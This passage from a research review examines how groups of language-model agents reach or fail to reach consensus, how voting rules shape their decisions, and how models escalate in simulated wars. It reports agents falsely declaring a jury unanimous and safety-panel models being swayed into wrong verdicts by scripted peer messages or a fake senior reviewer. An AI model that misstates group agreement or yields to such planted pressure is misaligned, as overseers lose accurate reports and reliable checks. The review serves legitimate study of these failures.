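Jones and colleagues also found that groups agreed less often when their agents made more stubborn moves, meaning choices against the majority of their neighbours (a correlation of −0.44). Part of this link is automatic, because consensus is impossible while any agent keeps choosing the other colour.

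### A jury that cannot convict

*12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) recreated the jury from the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit a young man accused of murder. Each of the twelve agents received one juror's personality and the full case file. In most runs, it also received that juror's opening vote, so the jury started at 11–1 for guilty. The agents voted after every twelve turns, and the jury counted as hung if three votes in a row brought no change.

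Seventeen of the 18 runs ended in a hung jury and the other in an acquittal. Juries of GPT-4o agents changed about one vote per run, while juries of Llama-4-Scout agents changed between two and six on average, depending on the instructions. The opening votes therefore mostly persisted, but they did not produce the verdict the majority wanted. Under majority rule, a jury that started at 11–1 for conviction and changed one vote would have convicted.

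The prompts may explain why this looks inconsistent with the finding that agents yield to majorities, which suggests that one dissenter facing eleven opponents should be easy to sway. The prompts described the dissenter as unshakeable in his commitment to justice and his angriest opponent as absolutely certain of the defendant's guilt. An agent that kept its vote may simply have been playing its assigned role.

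Some agents, particularly Llama agents, announced that the jury was unanimous when it was not, and a few wrote stage directions for leaving the room. A composite AI system should therefore count the members' votes itself instead of trusting an agent's statement that everyone agrees.

### Agreement that does not last

An early majority dissolves more easily with some models than with others. Ruan and colleagues counted how many answers changed after one exchange. On difficult exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B changed 64 of 100 answers and its accuracy rose from 43% to 79%, whereas DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, changed only one. On competition mathematics, Llama changed 70 of 90 answers and DeepSeek-R1 changed 10. Stopping a group at its first majority would therefore be risky with Llama agents but would rarely matter with DeepSeek-R1 agents.

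Their remedy is to wait until an agreement has lasted for several rounds. This optimistically assumes that agents can match the best reasoning they see, so later agreements should be at least as good as earlier ones. But debate can also spread errors, as it did in Wynn's teams, so an agreement can last because all the agents have adopted the same mistake.

In some groups, the majority answer keeps changing from round to round and never settles. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found that putting some agents in charge of others reduced this oscillation but not the overall failure rate.

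### Agreement that comes too soon

Unlike the agents in the hung juries, those in another comparison with human groups agreed far too easily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) used recorded discussions of the Wason card task. Participants see cards with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and must decide which ones to turn over to test a rule such as "every card with a vowel has an even number on the back". The right choice is every vowel and every odd number.

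Shao built a matching group of DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents for each of 100 human groups, starting each agent with the answer one participant had given before the discussion. About a fifth of the people never wrote a message, and a silent member's initial answer could prevent unanimity. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone wrote a message, 51.1% ended in full agreement. The rate for the matching agent groups was 85.2% in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, but a second comparison, based on 98 groups and the answers people actually submitted, gave almost the same gaps.

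In another condition, agents could not see their peers' messages, so this condition is close to a matched control in which agents work alone. The table shows the share of all 100 groups that fully agreed on a right or a wrong answer by the end.

| Mode | Right, peers hidden | Wrong, peers hidden | Right, peers visible | Wrong, peers visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 26.3% | 4.7% | 55.0% | 32.0% |
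| Reasoning | 91.0% | 0% | 88.3% | 11.7% |

In chat mode, seeing peers' responses increased agreement by 56 points, and almost half of the increase was agreement on wrong answers. In reasoning mode, most groups would have agreed without any discussion because each agent found the right answer alone. Discussion brought the remaining groups to agreement but also introduced errors.

Reasoning agents may have already known the puzzle. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 98.7% of the reasoning groups still reached full agreement, but 74.0% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. Shao did not test this version with peers hidden, so the agents may have made the same mistake independently rather than persuading one another.

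When a group agrees unanimously, its members may have skipped the argument, or they may have examined their differences quickly and well. To tell these cases apart, Pitre and colleagues labelled what happened in 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer and 500 that ended in a right one. Reasoning errors were equally common in both sets, at 35%, but premature consensus appeared in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones. Hindsight may account for some of this gap, because the failed debates were labelled starting from a summary of what had gone wrong, while the successful ones were labelled with the outcome hidden.

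Consensus problems became more common in the second round, when agents first saw one another's answers. After a premature consensus, agents were about 1.6 times as likely as usual to ignore a later correction. On questions that required combining several facts, giving agents a search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%, while increasing the group from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

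Consensus also tends to form around the answer that was ahead at the start. Batra and colleagues found that when three copies of a model split 2–1 and later became unanimous, they settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases.

Knop, Hendriks and Sturm (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration*, compared agents with human groups and found that when an agent asked its peers for their opinions, they tended to agree quickly. The group then skipped the stage at which people usually develop and question a proposal. Asking for the strongest objection instead might lead to more scrutiny, but the study did not test this.

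### What makes agents stubborn or agreeable

The choice of model matters, but its effect depends on the prompt. When Ersoz instructed the jurors to weigh all the evidence and update if a counterargument was sound, the average number of changed votes rose from 2 to 6 in the Llama juries and stayed at 1 in the GPT-4o juries. Ersoz attributes the difference to GPT-4o's heavier training on human feedback, which may have taught it to be consistent. The experiment cannot confirm that explanation, because the two models differ in many other ways and each condition had only three runs.

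Speaking order can change how stubborn or agreeable a model appears. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also had the models answer in turn. When GPT-4.1 followed Claude, the two agreed in the first round on nearly 90% of dilemmas, compared with 66% when they answered simultaneously. When Claude followed GPT-4.1, they agreed on only about 40%, so Claude disagreed more often after reading GPT-4.1's verdict than without seeing it.

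A statistical model of all the debates estimates GPT's two tendencies separately. The odds that GPT would choose a verdict were 8.7 times as high if it had seen another model choose that verdict earlier in the same round, and 8.3 times as high if GPT had chosen it in the previous round. GPT seems easy to influence until it has answered and hard to influence afterwards. Experimenters need private opening ratings to measure a choice shift, but if other models behave like GPT, collecting those ratings could make agents less likely to change their positions in the debate that follows. Hiding an agent's own earlier rating from it would test this.

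Roles also affect how readily agents agree. In Shao's replay, telling agents to stay true to their assigned participant reduced full agreement from 98.7% to 81.7% in chat mode. Reminding them every turn of their starting answer did not reduce it further. Ersoz's jurors had much stronger roles, with fixed arguments and temperaments, and they deadlocked. When Ersoz removed the assigned votes but kept the personalities, five of the six juries still failed to agree, so the votes alone do not explain the deadlock.

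The kind of question may matter as much as the roles. Shao ran the same replay on a classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, a question with no correct answer. The agents held on to their assigned opinions more firmly than the students did. This is weak evidence, since the study had only 20 students in five groups, but it fits the contrast between the card task and the jury. Agents can abandon an assigned answer when they find a better one, but a dispute over values may not give them that reason to change.

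The effect of stakes is the least certain, because none of these experiments varied stakes alone. Agents with nothing at stake often failed to agree on a number, and ChatGPT agents with competing payoffs usually agreed on a colour, but the two games used different models and rules. Experimenters could test the effect directly in the colour game by keeping the network and model constant and lowering the payoff for the less preferred colour from £0.15 to £0.05. If agents respond to stakes, they should then give way less often, because agreeing on the other side's colour would earn them less.

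## How the voting rule changes the decision

When a group cannot agree, its decision rule determines what it does. The same five members casting the same votes can produce a system that fights in most disputes under one rule and almost never fights under another.

### Five votes under three rules

Suppose that five agents advise on a long series of disputes. Each votes to fight in 40% of them, independently of the others.

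- Under majority rule, the group fights when at least three agents vote to fight, which happens in 31.7% of disputes.
- If backing down needs unanimity, a single vote to fight is enough. All five vote to back down in 0.6⁵ = 7.8% of disputes, so the group fights in the other 92.2%.
- If fighting needs unanimity, the group fights in 0.4⁵ = 1.0% of disputes.

The two unanimity rules require the same amount of agreement and differ only in their default outcome. The agents are unanimous in 8.8% of disputes, and both rules then lead to the same action. In the other 91.2% the agents are split, and the default applies. A designer who tells the agents to agree on a response, without saying what happens if they don't, has therefore not specified what the system should do in most disputes. If backing down means accepting an offer that expires at midnight, the system will back down only if the agents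 are unanimous, even if nobody intended that.

Conformity weakens the effect of the voting rule because the rule matters only when agents disagree. If all five agents copy one of them, the group chooses to fight 40% of the time under every rule. If they all adopt the opening majority's view before the vote, it does so 31.7% of the time under every rule. A designer who requires unanimity for fighting, expecting to hold the rate near 1%, could lose that safeguard by letting the agents talk until they agree.

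Votes can also be correlated when agents never communicate. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 models vote separately on questions with known answers, such as whether a program is correct. They estimated how strongly the models' underlying judgments were correlated, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. The correlation averaged about 0.6 between open-weight models from different families. When one model answered the same questions repeatedly, the median correlation was close to 1.

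The table applies their mathematical model to the five agents above. It assumes that votes to fight would be as correlated as errors on factual questions, but nobody has measured how correlated those votes are.

| How the agents vote | Majority | Backing down needs unanimity | Fighting needs unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 31.7% | 92.2% | 1.0% |
| With a correlation of 0.6 | 38% | 71% | 13% |
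| Identically | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Five copies of one model may behave almost like a single agent under any voting rule. Using models from different families preserves part of the rule's effect on the decision.

The best voting rule depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose each of five independent agents votes to fight in 70% of the disputes where fighting is right and in 30% of those where settling is right, and the two kinds of dispute are equally common. If both mistakes are equally bad, majority rule has the lowest expected loss. If a needless fight is four times as bad as a needless concession, requiring four votes to fight is better than requiring three or five. In Li and Hai's tests, choosing the threshold according to how bad each mistake was reduced the average loss by about 13% compared with majority rule, and also allowing for correlated errors increased the reduction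 to about 16%. They could calculate this because they knew the right answers. Someone designing a system for disputes would have to estimate both how bad each mistake is and how often the agents are wrong.

### A bluffing game between teams

People change how they vote when the rule changes, which the arithmetic above does not account for. In *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games*, Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel (2025) measured this in a game that resembles simplified poker.

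The first mover represents a country under threat. A coin flip makes it strong or weak, and only the first mover knows the result. It can concede, losing *a* points to the second mover, or escalate. If it escalates, the second mover can back down, losing *a* points to the first mover, or fight. The first mover wins a fight if it is strong and loses if it is weak. The fight adds *s* points to the first mover's gain or loss and *r* points to the second mover's. A weak first mover that escalates is bluffing, and a second mover that fights is calling the possible bluff.

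The standard prediction is an equilibrium in which neither side could gain by changing its strategy. Strong first movers always escalate. Weak ones bluff with probability r/(2a + r), so the second mover does equally well by fighting or backing down. Second movers fight with probability 2a/(2a + s), so a weak first mover does equally well by bluffing or not bluffing. These probabilities are the same whether a player is one person or a team, and whatever voting rule a team uses.

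The researchers ran 19 sessions with 334 participants at two California universities. Some participants played alone against another individual. Others played in teams of five against another team, either under majority rule or under a rule that made the team escalate or fight unless all five members voted not to. Team members voted simultaneously and did not talk. Everyone played four versions of the game for money, ten rounds of each, and faced new opponents every round. In the team sessions, teammates also changed every round.

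The table shows how often weak first movers escalated and second movers fought. The numbers in brackets are *a*, *s* and *r*.

| Game | Player | Standard prediction | Individuals | Majority teams | Teams needing unanimity to back down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (10, 5, 5) | Weak first mover | 20% | 62.4% | 56.9% | 57.1% |
| 1 | Second mover | 80% | 71.9% | 76.8% | 100% |
| 2 (4, 16, 4) | Weak first mover | 33% | 32.0% | 12.7% | 31.8% |
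| 2 | Second mover | 33% | 58.8% | 41.7% | 92.0% |
| 3 (3, 15, 15) | Weak first mover | 71% | 38.6% | 24.0% | 48.8% |
| 3 | Second mover | 29% | 33.6% | 19.4% | 55.2% |
| 4 (4, 4, 16) | Weak first mover | 67% | 74.9% | 72.2% | 69.6% |
| 4 | Second mover | 67% | 39.0% | 45.9% | 84.8% |

Second-mover teams fought much more often in all four games when backing down needed unanimity. Weak first-mover teams also escalated more in games 2 and 3, but their behaviour hardly changed in games 1 and 4. These observed rates, from the paper's table, contradict its discussion and conclusion, which state that unanimity made weak first-mover teams escalate less. The share of individual members who voted to escalate did fall in all four games.

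A rough calculation for game 2 shows how members can vote for escalation less often while their team escalates more. If each vote were independent and had the same chance of favouring escalation, a team rate of 12.7% under majority rule would imply that about 27% of votes favoured escalation. Under the unanimity rule, a team rate of 31.8% would require only about 7%. If members had kept voting as they did under majority rule, their teams would have escalated about 79% of the time under unanimity, so the members' caution offset much, but not all, of the rule's effect.

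### Why members change their votes

Kim and colleagues explain these results with team equilibrium, a concept that the same three economists introduced in *Games Played by Teams of Players* (2022). All members of a team receive the same payoff, but each also has a small private leaning toward one action or the other. Each member votes for whichever action looks better after that leaning is added to the expected payoff. The probability of a vote to fight is then

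v = 1 / (1 + e^(−λΔ))

Here Δ is the expected payoff of fighting minus that of backing down, and λ measures how strongly members respond to payoffs. If λ is 0, members vote at random. The voting rule converts v into the team's probability of fighting, as in the five-agent example. The two teams are in equilibrium when each votes this way with correct expectations about the other.

In this theory, a change of voting rule affects a team's votes by changing how its opponent behaves. In game 2, second-mover teams fought 41.7% of the time under majority rule, so bluffing earned a weak first mover about 2 points less on average than conceding. When backing down needed unanimity, they fought 92.0% of the time and bluffing earned about 14 points less, which gave members good reason to stop voting for it. The researchers also suggest that members became cautious because one vote could commit the whole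 team. That may be true, but it is a different explanation, since members in the theory do not consider how likely their vote is to be decisive.

With a single value of λ for all the games, rules and roles, team equilibrium accounted for 76% of the variation in observed rates, compared with 12% for the standard equilibrium. It also correctly predicted whether behaviour would be above or below the standard equilibrium in 21 of 24 cases. Some of the rates it predicted were less accurate. For example, it predicted that weak first-mover teams in game 3 would escalate 51% of the time under majority rule, but they did so 24% of the time.

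Under either rule, teams responded to payoffs roughly one and a half times as strongly as individuals. Their behaviour was no closer to the standard equilibrium, because the best response to an opponent who departs from it is usually to depart from it too. In game 2, individuals bluffed 32.0% of the time, almost exactly the predicted 33%, but their opponents fought so often that bluffing lost an average of 6 points more than conceding. They should not have bluffed at all. Majority teams bluffed 12.7% of the time, so they were further from the prediction but made this mistake less often.

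The voting rule itself also biased decisions. In the researchers' statistical model, when fighting and backing down had equal payoffs, individuals fought about 51% of the time, majority-rule teams 44%, and teams that needed unanimity to back down 82%.

Participants in this experiment could not talk to their teammates. The researchers did not test language models or the opposite rule, under which fighting needs unanimity. An agent would have to know the rule and foresee its effect on the other side to adjust its vote as people did. If agents ignore the rule, its effect on a composite system could be closer to the 79% calculated above than to the 31.8% that human teams reached.

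### What a shared message does to a panel

For models, the clearest evidence on voting comes from safety panels, in which several models vote on whether a piece of content is harmful. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six open-weight models judge items alone and then again after reading six scripted lines attributed to peers. The models did not see one another's real votes. The panel flagged an item as unsafe if at least four of the six voted to flag it.

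The table shows how often harmless items were wrongly flagged.

| What the models saw | Average model | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| No peers | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Six peers who abstained | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Six peers who called the item unsafe | 87.5% | 100% |

In the first two rows, voting corrected some of the models' mistakes, but fewer than it could have, because the models tended to misjudge the same items when alone. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have produced false alarms on 8.6% of items instead of 21.6%. In the last row, the message had already pushed most of the models to the same wrong verdict, and the vote made that verdict certain. Majority rule amplifies whichever answer most members favour, including one they have just picked up from a shared message.

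The panel's decision also depends on how it handles ties, which are possible with six voters. This panel treated a 3–3 tie as safe. If six independent models each flagged 56.5% of harmless items, the panel would flag 47% of them under this rule but 77% if ties counted as unsafe. A stricter rule would also have given some protection against the misleading message. Given the average of 87.5%, a panel requiring all six votes would have wrongly flagged between 25% and 87.5% of harmless items, though it would also have missed more harmful ones.

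The models were swayed much more by warnings than by reassurance. Among those that disagreed with the message, 75.3% switched when told the item was unsafe, but only 16.8% switched when told it was safe. The two groups contained different mixtures of models and items, which may explain part of this gap. In a dispute, agents with a similar bias would react more to a colleague's warning of an attack than to a colleague's assurance that the other side is bluffing. Whether that leads to escalation depends on which action they treat as cautious.

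Hu and Qu did not include a condition without a speaker here, so part of the effect may come from the text alone. Newer models also varied widely. When the message called a harmless item unsafe, GPT-4.1 mini switched in 8% to 20% of cases, depending on the dataset, and GPT-5.4 mini switched in 12% to 58%.

### Voting against consensus

Designers of multi-agent systems use several decision rules but rarely compare them. Of the systems surveyed in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), 20.6% decide by unanimous consensus and 13.4% let a judge evaluate the arguments. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues compared seven rules using groups of three agents with different personas. Under the consensus rules, agents took turns stating whether they agreed with the previous message, and the discussion ended once enough of them agreed. Under the voting rules, they discussed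 for three rounds and then voted on the agents' final answers.

With Llama 3 8B, voting scored an average of 13.2 points higher than consensus on three reasoning tests, and consensus scored 2.8 points higher on three knowledge tests. Two thirds of the reasoning gap comes from a set of murder mysteries on which the small model had trouble following the instructions, both under consensus and when working alone. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024), the thesis behind the paper, also gives results for the larger Llama 3 70B. Its table includes a single agent that reasons step by step and a judge, which is a new agent that reads the final answers and writes its own.

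| Test | Single agent | Voting | Consensus | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 75.5 | 73.8 | 72.7 | 72.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 60.8 | 54.6 | 57.2 | 58.0 |
| GPQA (expert science) | 45.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 | 42.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 68.0 | 69.9 | 56.4 | 65.7 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 78.2 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 82.9 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 66.8 | 59.6 | 60.9 | 64.2 |
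| Hard mathematics | 26.7 | 12.0 | 23.2 | 19.2 |

With this model, voting's lead on the same reasoning tests shrinks to 4.4 points, and consensus's lead on the knowledge tests shrinks to 0.7. Averaged over all seven tests, voting and consensus both score 56.4, the judge 57.9 and the single agent 60.3. The advice to use voting for reasoning and consensus for knowledge therefore has little support beyond the small model.

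The reading test shows a more lasting difference. Some of its questions have no answer in the text, and the right response is to say so. In the 8B groups, consensus did better on these questions and voting did better on the rest, so which rule appears more accurate depends on how many unanswerable questions the test contains. A rule can reduce one kind of mistake and increase another without improving the group's judgment, just as requiring more votes to fight prevents some needless fights but causes more needless concessions.

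The comparison does not isolate the effect of the rule, because voting groups also talked for longer. They averaged 3.38 rounds, compared with 1.42 for consensus groups, most of which stopped at the first sign of agreement.

Approval voting often produced no decision, because each agent can vote for as many answers as it likes and agreeable agents approved nearly all of them. On the MMLU test, 59% of the groups of 8B models were still tied when time ran out. The system then defaulted to the first agent's answer, so an agent's place in the speaking order could matter more than anyone's vote. A composite AI system that asks its members which responses to a crisis they find acceptable could have the same problem.

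### Secret first ballots, open rounds and a deciding chair

A secret first ballot records each agent's view before the others can influence it. Kaesberg and colleagues tested something similar on StrategyQA by having every agent draft an answer before reading anyone else's. This raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points over letting the first agent draft an answer for the others to revise. Restricting the agents further, so that they saw only one another's solutions from the previous round, raised it by 7.4 points. Limiting what the agents saw worked better than telling them to be more critical of one another, which added only 1.1 points.

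Anonymous voting seems to help less after agents have discussed the question. Kaesberg also varied what agents knew when they voted, including whether votes were public or anonymous, and reports that these changes had minimal impact. This appears to conflict with Bito's finding that most models conform more when their votes are not anonymous. The results may differ because Kaesberg's agents had already talked for three rounds and had little disagreement left to hide.

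Open rounds let agents share facts, but they also make the choice of rule less important. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment from 2000 in which a straw poll before the vote brought human juries' outcomes under unanimity closer to those under majority rule. Kaesberg's agents became slightly less accurate on StrategyQA as the number of rounds before the vote increased, though the results were noisy.

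A deciding chair avoids ties and deadlocks, so the group needs no default for them. In the five-agent example, a chair that ignored the others would fight in 40% of disputes, and one that always followed the majority would fight in 31.7%. The deciding agents that Ko and colleagues tested were closer to the second kind, since their accuracy collapsed once most of their advisers argued for a wrong answer. Appointing a chair may therefore just reproduce majority rule, with the added risk that the chair misreads the votes.

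Economic theory suggests why a divided group might want a chair in negotiations. In a model by Anesi and a co-author, every member of the group favours more aggressive proposals than they would alone. Such proposals reveal more about how determined the other side is, which reduces disagreement within the group. They also make the talks more likely to fail, so the members eventually hand all authority to one person. The argument depends on members having conflicting interests, so it would not apply to five agents with identical goals.

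The chair should probably speak last, because some votes may only repeat a view the chair announces before the ballot. Hu and Qu replaced the six peers with one "senior" reviewer who wrongly called harmful items safe. Qwen2.5-7B then changed 99.4% of its correct verdicts and Llama-3.1-8B changed 75.8%, while two of the six models tested changed none.

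## Settlement or escalation in simulated crises

Language models often escalate in simulated international crises, but the experiments do not show whether deliberation makes them escalate more, because most use a single agent for each state. In the closest exception, one model writes the whole conversation among six imaginary officials, so no separate agents deliberate. For now, researchers can study how a group shift would affect the chance of a settlement only with a bargaining model, using assumed shifts rather than measured ones.

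### A wargame with an imaginary team

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared how language models and 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, played a wargame. Chinese militia boats crowd a US aircraft carrier group near Taiwan, and the players act as senior officials advising the president. In the first move, they set the rules for opening fire and for using a new AI-controlled defence system. By the second, the system has fired on Chinese boats and caused many casualties. The players choose any number of responses from a list that includes diplomacy, sanctions, cyber operations and attack.

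The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all since superseded. Each received the briefing and descriptions of six players, then either stated the team's decision directly or wrote out the team's discussion first. In the main comparison with the experts, this discussion was about 1,050 words per move.

All three models chose more actions, and more aggressive ones, when they wrote a discussion first. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts' level of aggressiveness and took GPT-4o past it. However, all three models chose "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the experts did.

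The aggressiveness score partly reflects how many actions a team chooses. Lamparth and colleagues subtract the number of de-escalatory actions from the number of aggressive ones and adjust for the total. In the second move, 12 of the 14 available actions count as aggressive, including deterrence to preserve the status quo and domestic intelligence gathering. A team that chooses diplomacy and foreign intelligence scores zero. If it adds domestic intelligence and an information campaign, its score rises, although it is no closer to attacking. The number of actions cannot explain the whole increase in aggressiveness, because after longer discussions the models also chose the most passive first-move options, such as holding fire at all costs, less often.

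The imaginary officials hardly deliberated. Almost all of them spoke once, stated a preference and agreed with the others. The only exception was a brief discussion of the new weapon's accuracy. Telling the model that the officials had to reach agreement through discussion did not change this. In some games, Lamparth and colleagues described every official on a team as a "strict pacifist", and in others as an "aggressive sociopath". The decisions of these two kinds of team did not differ significantly in either move.

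One model wrote every line, so this result does not show how separate agents would behave. An imaginary pacifist has no instructions or memory of its own, and the same model writes both its arguments and the other officials' lines. Agents that each receive only their own role may keep to it more firmly, as Ersoz's jurors did. The experiment also does not include each official's opening view, so it cannot measure a choice shift.

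It does show that a single model can become more aggressive just by writing an imaginary discussion before it decides. An experimenter who compared a discussion among five real agents with one agent's direct answer could mistake this effect for peer influence. The matched solo control should therefore include a version in which one agent writes an imaginary discussion as long as the real one. The human teams can't help separate the two effects because all of them talked before deciding.

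### One agent per state

In the other wargames, each state's decision comes from one model with no advisers. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight agents, all running on the same model, govern eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, an agent could send messages and take up to three other actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers scored each action's severity from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike, so offsetting one strike would take 30 acts of de-escalation.

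All five models tested escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 days. When the game began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02, an increase of 156% (the paper incorrectly gives 256%). Nuclear strikes made up 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions in these games and about 7% of those of GPT-4-Base, a version without the training that teaches models to follow instructions and avoid harm. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons.

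Rivera's agents exchanged messages only with other governments, so the experiment provides no evidence about deliberation within a government.

Newer models escalate in such exercises too. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and options as groups of students in four crisis simulations, three of which had two rounds. Every model chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, and so did the students. Depending on the model, the models' choices matched the students' on 25% to 54% of decisions in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. The students decided in groups and the models did not, so the comparison can't separate the effect of discussion from the difference between people and models.

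The models explained their choices mostly in terms of cooperation, stability and reducing risk, even as their actions became more severe. In a committee, where agents read one another's explanations, an agent might accept a severe measure because a peer described it as a way to keep the peace.

#### Nuclear crises without concessions

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move and then simultaneously chose an action. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows how often each model reached three of the higher levels.

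| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column overstates how extreme GPT-5.2's choices were. The simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more severe one to represent an accident. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way, while Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

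The models de-escalated only by reducing the violence. None ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was "Return to Start Line", which made up 6.9% of all choices.

This result is weak evidence about settlements. Every game ended with a winner, so a concession mostly helped the opponent, and some scenarios included a warning that a state would lose its allies if it backed down. A model that refuses to concede in such a game might still accept a deal that leaves both sides better off than fighting.

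Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour. In games without a deadline, its median peak escalation was nuclear posturing, and it lost all four games against other models. In games with one, its median peak was above the level of a strategic nuclear threat, and it won six of eight. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. Still, testers should also present an offer that is about to expire to any composite AI system that has shown restraint in open-ended tests.

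#### The same question asked five times

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) removed the opponent and asked eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers. They chose nuclear use itself less than 2% of the time.

These rates look much lower than Payne's, partly because Payne counts games and Jensen and colleagues count single answers. A model that used nuclear weapons on 2% of turns, independently each time, would use them at least once in about a third of 20-turn games. That is still well below the 64% to 86% in Payne's games, so the pressure from an opponent or the stakes in the scenarios probably matter as well. The two studies also used different models.

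Each model answered every question five times, with the options in a new order each time. All five answers matched on 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, the model chose a mix of nuclear and non-nuclear options across the five answers. This share ranged from 13% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 42% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

The five answers are in effect the votes of a committee of five copies that never talk to each other. On about a quarter of the escalation prompts, the committee would split over whether to choose a nuclear option, and the outcome would depend on its voting rule. An experimenter could use these answers as the opening votes, let the five copies exchange reasons, and then ask them to vote again. For a matched control, the experimenter could ask other copies to reconsider alone.

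The country a model advised affected its answers more than the added sentences about threats to national survival and nuclear strikes. The models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers on average when they advised North Korea and in about 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine. Agents in a committee would normally all advise the same country, so combining their votes would not cancel any bias that came from the country's name.

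The benchmark also doesn't let agents bargain by making counteroffers or accepting on conditions, though they can choose not to escalate. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all the topics, the alternatives they gave often combined the listed options or attached conditions to them.

### How instructions change escalation

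Escalation also depends on what the agents are told to think about. Elbaum and Panter (*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, 2025) reran Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, and changed either the prompt or the temperature. The table shows the average escalation score over ten runs of each version.

| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
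| A short summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| An instruction to think about balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| An instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |

Rivera's agents already had to write down private thoughts before acting, so the most effective instruction probably changed what the agents thought about more than how much they wrote. A committee's agenda might also change what its agents think about. Five agents discussing how to reduce the risk of war could reach a different decision from five discussing how to respond to an attack, even with the same file and voting rule. If an experiment gives its groups only one agenda, researchers could mistake the effect of the agenda for the effect of deliberation.

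Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one small model in one game. The agents still escalated over time even with the de-escalation instruction, although their average score on the last day was 6.5, compared with 11.1 without it. The researchers also did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a government that gave up everything it wanted could score very well.

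Lowering the temperature to make each agent more restrained might also make a committee's members disagree less often when the committee is wrong. Some of Okawa's groups became nearly unanimous at low temperatures even when their members had only a weak bias.

Instructions that mention restraint can also fail to produce it. Lamparth and colleagues compared games with and without the president's three priorities in the briefing. In order, these were to protect US personnel, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. With the priorities included, GPT-3.5 ordered fire on Chinese vessels in about 17 percentage points more of its games, and GPT-4 became less likely to choose two of the options for holding fire. The models may have been following the first two priorities at the expense of the third.

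### Advisers inside one state

In *War and Peace (WarAgent)*, Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023) came closer to modelling discussion within a state. They simulated the two world wars and China's Warring States period with one agent for each country, and each country agent had a "secretary". The country agent proposed actions, and the secretary checked them and suggested changes for up to four rounds. If the two still disagreed, the secretary made the changes itself.

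However, the secretary checked only the format and basic logic of a plan. For example, it would stop Austria-Hungary from accepting an alliance that Britain had never offered. It was not asked to argue for or against war, so its role was closer to reviewing a decision than debating it.

None of these experiments gives a state several adviser agents and compares their decision with their opening views or with the decision of a matched agent acting alone, so none can isolate the effect of deliberation on the choice to settle or escalate. The wider literature is also thin. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened 79,954 papers and found only 12 relevant evaluations of AI systems in foreign policy. They worked mainly from titles and abstracts up to April 2026, so they could have missed a study that describes its advisers only in the main text.

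Kertzer's human groups were about as prone to hawkish biases as individuals, but that finding cannot replace the missing experiment with language-model agents. A direct test could give each leader in an existing wargame five separate advisers. Before and after the discussion, each adviser would privately state the worst settlement it would still prefer to fighting. Measuring the change in that minimum would be more useful than measuring the change in an aggressiveness score, because the minimum determines whether the two sides can still make a deal.

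### How a group shift changes the settlement range

Suppose two sides are dividing something worth 100, such as territory or revenue. If they fight, each expects to get 50 but lose 10 in the war, leaving it with 40. Each side therefore prefers any share above 40 to fighting, so the settlement range for the first side's share runs from 40 to 60. James Fearon made this kind of reasoning standard in the study of war in 1995.

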